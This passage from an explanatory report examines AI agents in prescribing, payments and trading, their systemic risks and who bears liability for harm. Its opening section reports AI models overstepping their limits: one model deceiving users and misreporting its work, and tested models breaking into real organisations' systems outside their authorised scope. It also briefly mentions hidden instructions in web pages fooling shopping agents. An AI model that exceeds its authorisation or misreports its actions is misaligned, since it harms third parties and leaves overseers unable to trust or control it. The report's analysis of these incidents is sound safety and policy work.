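An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to manipulate it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

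*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of both behaviors, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). News reports did not give the scores, so outsiders can't judge how often these behaviors occurred. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended, according to IANS, but no report connects those incidents with this model.

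In finance and medicine, inaccurate reporting may be the more serious of the two problems. Reviewers who check decisions afterward need an accurate record of what the system did. If an agent writes its own log and leaves out a payment, the reviewer will approve a false record. The log should therefore come from the bank's or pharmacy's software, which records each instruction as it arrives.

Anthropic's models went further during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic reported that when the models' search led them to real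 systems, they treated these as part of the exercise.

These incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found no others as severe. The evaluation organisation METR agreed to investigate independently. In the exposure formula, the fourth incident's detection time would be about seven months, even though Anthropic has far better tools for searching its records than a typical clinic does.

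In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

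In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security but also identified two problems with the models' behaviour. The models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The rate of 9 in 43 does not apply to a payment or prescribing system, because the testers had asked the model to break into a network and had switched off the safeguards used in released models. Doctronic's AI has a much narrower job. If its only route to a pharmacy is a program that accepts renewals of about 190 listed drugs, a model that exceeds its instructions can submit a bad renewal but cannot order an unlisted drug such as morphine.

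The incidents are evidence against relying on a model's restraint as a control, because a capable model may find reasons why an instruction doesn't apply. More capable models may also be better at finding routes the designers overlooked, such as a settings page accessible with the payment login.

In the four incidents, as at Knight Capital, people were relying on a limit that was not in force. The testers believed the models had no internet access. A company that relies on a drug list or spending cap should therefore test it before the system goes live and after every change. It could submit an order for a forbidden drug or a payment over the cap through the same channel the agent uses, and confirm that the software refuses it.

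### Many agents, one model

Even agents that stay within their limits can cause trouble if they all act alike. The Mills Review warns that reliance on similar models, data and technology suppliers could lead to herding and create common points of failure. A change or fault in a widely used model could affect many firms at once.

Suppose ten companies each use a different model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten companies have one in the same year is practically zero. If the companies share a model, that chance is 1%. The average number of failures is the same, but when a shared model fails, customers can't switch to an unaffected company among the ten. Similarly, a patient who sought a second opinion from another renewal service could get the same mistake.

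Agents can also behave alike even when none of them malfunctions. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others entirely. A model update could change which products the agents choose, so a small manufacturer might lose most of its orders overnight without changing its product or price.

The Review's main example is savings. If enough people delegated their finances to agents through a trusted system, the agents might move money continuously in search of the best return for each customer. Mills says this "could, in theory" change prices and products in markets such as savings and insurance.

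If 2 million people each let an agent manage £5,000 at the same bank, a rate cut of a tenth of a percentage point could lead every agent to move its customer's money the same night. Each transfer would be small, authorised and probably good for the customer, but together they would take £10 billion out of the bank. A limit on individual transfers would not prevent this. Similarly, in the flash crash of 2010, programs that worked as designed disrupted the market together.

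Savers could benefit at first. Banks can pay low rates partly because many customers never move their money, and active agents would force banks to compete. But banks use deposits to fund long-term loans such as mortgages. If deposits could leave overnight, banks might hold more cash, charge more for loans or require notice before withdrawals. Customers without agents could get worse terms than they have now.

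People can cause a bank run without AI. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. AI agents could make such a run faster because they operate around the clock and don't rely on word of mouth. They might also prevent one if they checked the bank's accounts and deposit insurance instead of copying other depositors. The outcome would depend on what their designers told them to optimise.

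The danger would be smaller if each agent waited a random number of days, up to 30, because the £10 billion would then leave at about £333 million a day. Most customers would lose little by waiting, since a tenth of a percentage point of interest on £5,000 is worth about 40p a month. But no individual agent has a reason to wait during a real run, so voluntary delays would probably fail when they mattered most. Notice periods or bank-wide limits would be more reliable, but they might leave customers unable to reach their money in an emergency.

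No single firm can see whether its customers' agents are making the same moves as everyone else's, so Mills wants the FCA to develop AI tools that look for patterns across firms, under what he calls an Agentic Supervisory Model. The tools would speed up detection, but somebody would still need the authority to slow the transfers.

### What has already happened

Simple programs caused the largest losses from automated action in finance, in Knight Capital's failure and Robodebt. Both cases are good evidence of what happens when software repeats an error at scale, but they don't show how often a language model will make one.

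Language-model agents have caused smaller known losses in finance, such as those in the Alpha Arena trading contest. Their intrusions during cybersecurity tests also affected real organisations. Nobody had reported a serious incident in the first months of Utah's pilot, but doctors were approving every renewal. The manipulation results come from tests, and the mass movement of savings is a projection. Davidovic and Tourpe also describe highly correlated behaviour among payment agents as a possible risk.

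The four kinds of work carry their greatest risks in different places. In the table, "strongest limit" means the one that would still work if the AI were wrong or someone had manipulated it.

| Work | Can people undo an error? | Scale of one fault | Speed of detection | Strongest available limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | Yes until the patient takes the drug, but often not afterwards | Every patient whose case has the same feature, such as an unseen test result | Often weeks or months, unless a test or symptom reveals it | A fixed drug list, with a recent laboratory result required for drugs that need monitoring |
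| Payments | Often for cards, but rarely for instant transfers or stablecoins | Every customer whose agent uses the same software | Minutes if the customer sees an alert, or weeks if nobody reads the statement | Named payees and a total spending cap, enforced by software the agent can't change |
| Trading | Rarely, since exchanges cancel few completed trades | Thousands of trades a second, with effects on other investors | Seconds if software compares orders and positions with their limits | A limit on the firm's total position that automatically disconnects the program |
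| Debt recovery | Refunds are possible, but they don't undo hardship | Hundreds of thousands of people under one rule | Months or years if it depends on complaints | A block on any demand without verified records for the period in question |

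## Who answers when the machine's decision does harm?

Drug lists and spending caps reduce the number of people an AI harms. Anyone it still harms may want compensation, but nobody can sue software, so the claim has to be against a person or a company.

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews lisinopril for the man with rising potassium, and he spends a week in hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm. His claim depends on negligence law. If the woman who wanted size 9 running shoes receives size 8, or her agent pays a fake shop, her claim depends mostly on payments law.

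### The patient's claim

In its contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave up only the state's enforcement of certain licensing rules. People harmed by the AI keep all their legal remedies, so the man can still sue the company. Suing the state would be harder, because Utah law generally protects it from claims over licensing decisions. Doctronic has also agreed to hold both state agencies harmless from claims that arise from its work.

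In an American malpractice case, a patient usually has to show that a clinician owed them a duty of care, did less than a competent colleague would have, and caused their injury as a result. If no clinician saw the renewal, a court must first decide whether to hold the company to a doctor's standard or to treat the AI as a defective product. American courts disagree about whether software is a product.

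The man's lawyer could argue that a competent doctor would have checked his potassium. Doctronic could answer that many doctors renew prescriptions without looking at a blood test, so its AI did no worse than ordinary practice. But Doctronic's protocol has the AI ask about monitoring tests, which suggests the company knew the tests mattered. The protocol also requires a log of every decision point, so the man could probably prove what the AI had asked him. He would still have to show that a proper check would have prevented the injury.

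He could also sue the doctor whose name is on the renewal. The state's promise not to discipline her does not protect her from a patient's lawsuit. That promise might no longer apply if she dealt directly with the patient or another health care provider, for example by phoning the man about his potassium or taking a pharmacist's call about him. This gives her a reason to avoid the conversations most likely to prevent an injury. The promise may also not cover a doctor who reads and approves renewals in the first phase, since she does more than lend her name.

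Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, which the company says holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*). An insurer can agree to pay claims on that basis, but it can't decide which standard a court will apply. Nolan doesn't give the policy's limit, which matters because one fault can injure many patients. If a policy paid at most $3 million a year and a fault seriously injured 30 people, they would get at most $100,000 each on average.

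The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now states that, before enrolling a patient, companies in its pilots must either buy malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Doctronic's original contract has no such clause, only a general requirement to have sufficient financial resources. If a self-insured company goes bankrupt, a patient who wins a case against it may collect nothing.

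Nolla's terms are stricter on the company in one respect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing* and Nolla's parent company forbids the company to exclude or limit, in the terms users accept, its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Doctronic's original contract provides that it does not itself limit patients' remedies, but it does not forbid the company to limit them in its terms of service. American courts are often reluctant to enforce such limits in medical cases, but a patient might have to go to court to find out whether a limit applies.

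Some insurers have begun adding special AI cover to doctors' insurance, while The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, had no exclusion for AI in October 2025 and would still defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim (Medical Economics (2025)).

Courts have not yet decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Michelle Mello told Marketplace that this is mostly because nobody has asked them to, according to Stanford Law School's summary of the interview. Federal law adds uncertainty. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on Doctronic's pilot, summarised by the University of Illinois College of Law, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen ask whether the company should have sought FDA authorisation, and whether a drug prescribed by an AI is "misbranded" because no licensed practitioner prescribed it.

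If a court found a breach of federal law, the man's lawyer might use it as evidence of negligence. The lack of FDA approval could also help the man's case. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer, and Doctronic has no such approval to rely on.

### Was the payment authorised?

Payment law protects people well against thieves. If a criminal steals the woman's card details, US law limits her loss to $50 on a credit card. On a debit card the limit is usually $50 or $500, depending on how quickly she reports the theft, but she can lose more if she waits too long. Card networks often reduce her loss to nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that her bank generally refunds her first. It can then pass the loss to the shop through a *chargeback*, a forced reversal of the payment,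 unless the shop can prove she authorised it.

In the UK and the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay the first £35 or €50, and can lose more if she was grossly negligent. It is up to the bank to prove that she authorised the payment, and a record that somebody used her card is not always enough.

AI agents make it harder to decide whether a customer authorised a payment. Under the official commentary on the US debit card rules, a customer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank that the person's transactions are no longer authorised. The commentary refers to people, such as relatives and co-workers. If a court applied it to software, the customer could have to pay for a purchase above the limit she had set, simply because she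 had connected the agent to her account.

| What goes wrong | United States | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses her stolen card details | Unauthorised, so her loss has a legal limit | Unauthorised, so the bank normally refunds her |
| Her agent pays $128 despite a $120 limit | Uncertain, and she may bear the whole loss on a debit card | Probably unauthorised if her consent to the bank included the limit |
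| Her agent buys size 8 and no limit covers size | Authorised, so she depends on the shop's returns policy | Authorised, but she can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days |
| A fake shop deceives her agent | Probably authorised, though she can often dispute a card charge for goods that never arrive | Probably authorised, with card disputes and, in the UK, possible fraud reimbursement |

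The size 8 purchase fits neither category, because nobody stole anything and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. But the woman never wanted those shoes. The signed mandate would protect her from a thief, but here it helps the bank prove that the purchase was valid.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, offers another approach. Davis Wright Tremaine distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets, from implied authority, which lets an agent use some discretion in completing the task. If the woman had bought size 9 for years, she could argue that the agent had no implied authority to buy size 8. The shop could reply that it saw only a valid mandate. When a human agent makes a careless purchase, the customer may have to pay the shop but can then claim the money from the agent. An AI agent has no money, so she would have to claim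 against the company that supplied it, under terms of service that the company wrote.

The company probably could not avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. That case concerned a company's statements to its own customer, so it doesn't settle how much a company owes when its agent follows a vague instruction badly.

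A UK and EU rule on unexpected amounts could help the man with the misread electricity meter. If his supplier collected £900 from his card, and his authorisation had set no exact amount, he would have eight weeks to ask for a refund on the ground that this was much more than he could reasonably have expected. But the rule covers only payments initiated by or through the payee, so it would not apply if his agent sent the supplier £900 by bank transfer.

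### Sharing the loss from a deceived agent

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Before these rules, banks could often refuse a refund because the customer had approved the payment. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving AI agents similarly, though they have not said they will.

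This would help the woman only if regulators treated a fraud on her agent as a fraud on her. The existing rules also let a bank deduct up to £100 from each claim, so on a £112 transfer to a fake shop she might get back only £12, with each bank paying £6. The rules don't cover ordinary disputes with honest sellers, such as over the wrong shoe size. The company that made the agent would pay nothing, even if a hidden instruction in a product listing had fooled the agent.

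Freshfields suggests that banks negotiate contracts under which agent developers share the losses. A large bank could require this of developers whose agents it has approved, but a customer may connect an agent from a developer the bank has never dealt with. If banks had to cover the losses every time an agent was deceived, they might block most agents.

The EU currently gives less protection to people who are deceived into approving a payment. In November 2025 its lawmakers agreed on rules that would require payment companies to refund customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank. These rules don't apply yet, and they might not cover a customer who pays a fake shoe shop.

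Freshfields notes that no current rule explicitly provides for software to prove a customer's identity, though a bank could issue the agent a limited token after the customer has identified herself. Mills lists liability as one of the foundations agents need, alongside identity and authority to act, and wants the FCA to help develop a trusted protocol for them.

### Rights against automated decisions

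Some laws give people a right to involve a human, which may prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include letting the person request human intervention and contest the result. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

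A company could try to avoid these restrictions by calling its software advisory. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

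The judgment looks at how people use a score in practice, whereas the FDA's exemption for advisory software depends on what the maker intends.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make solely automated decisions, unless those decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them object, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, so a human signature alone should not exempt it from these rules.

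These rights would help a patient whose renewal an AI had refused. They would do little for the man with rising potassium, because the AI gave him what he asked for and he had no reason to object. They also fit the woman's shoe purchase poorly, since her own agent made the choice. They might help her if her bank's software mistook the agent's rapid purchases for fraud and closed her account.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a high-risk system. The system must let its overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, although trained reviewers still miss errors.

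EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list does not include agents that only buy everyday goods such as shoes, and none of these rules cover patients in Utah.

### A named person at the bank

The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes it harder for a financial firm to blame a failure on its software. The firm must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. When the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban her if they prove that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

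When the British bank TSB moved accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use them properly. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. He was responsible for supervising the supplier, though he had not written the faulty software himself. The bank, not Abarca, paid customers about £32.7 million in compensation.

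No firm asked Mills to change this approach to accountability, and he concludes that it still applies to AI. But he expects responsibility to become harder to trace as models change and firms depend more on outside suppliers. For example, it is unclear what steps would be reasonable for a manager whose supplier updates its model every few weeks. According to Freshfields, a parliamentary committee has recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on how much assurance it expects from senior managers.

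The regime would give someone at the woman's bank a strong reason to check that the limits on agents work, but it would not pay for her shoes. It also doesn't cover a technology company that only supplies the agent. Utah, by contrast, has promised not to discipline its named doctor as long as she stays out of the case.

### Bills to make developers liable

Members of the US Congress have proposed both more and less liability for AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems much as they sue over defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI, provided the developers disclose enough about how it works. Neither bill has become law.

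The more recent SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That could help a company hacked by an AI agent. It might not help either of the injured people here, because both were using the AI themselves and may not count as third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

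One such state law has been in force in California since January 2026. It bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

The EU has gone further on physical injury. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under such a rule, the man could claim for his time in hospital if he showed that a prescribing AI was defective. The woman could not claim for the money she spent on the wrong shoes, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

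### Who should pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This test is useful for AI, though the answer differs between the two cases.

The *developer* can correct a fault for every customer at once and can include the cost of injuries in its price. The developer of the woman's agent could make it confirm her size before buying, which would cost almost nothing. But a company that supplies a general model to a prescribing service may not know that the service lacks patients' blood tests. If courts made the company pay for every such injury, it might stop serving medical companies, including careful ones.

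The *deploying firm* decides what the AI may do in a particular setting. Doctronic can require a recent potassium result before its AI renews lisinopril, and no other private party in the man's case could do this as cheaply for every patient. The argument is weaker for the woman's bank, which didn't choose her agent and can't tell from a valid mandate that she wanted size 9. The bank should pay when it lets through a purchase that breaks her limits, because it could have checked them.

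Firms that deploy AI can pass some of the cost of liability on to developers. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) recommends that healthcare organisations carefully negotiate licensing agreements with developers to reduce their risk. A hospital group can do this more easily than a small clinic, which may have to accept the developer's terms.

Making the *professional* liable gives a doctor a reason to read the record before she signs, and it gives the patient a defendant who probably has insurance. But in Doctronic's later phases the named doctor may never see the man's case, so liability could not make her more careful with it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. Liability makes more sense for a doctor who reviewed the renewal and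 had the time and records to do it properly. The shoe purchase involves no comparable professional.

The *user* knows things that nobody else does. The woman knew her shoe size and could have put it in the mandate, so it may be fair for her to pay to return the shoes if the screen clearly showed that any size would do. But she could not have seen an instruction hidden in a shop's web page. The man knew even less about his own risk, and he answered the AI's questions truthfully.

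The strongest case is for making the company that dealt with the customer pay first and letting it recover money from its suppliers. The man would claim against Doctronic and the woman against her agent's supplier, or against her bank if the payment broke her limits. Neither would have to work out which company's code had failed. This would raise prices, and it would protect customers only if those companies had insurance or enough money to pay.
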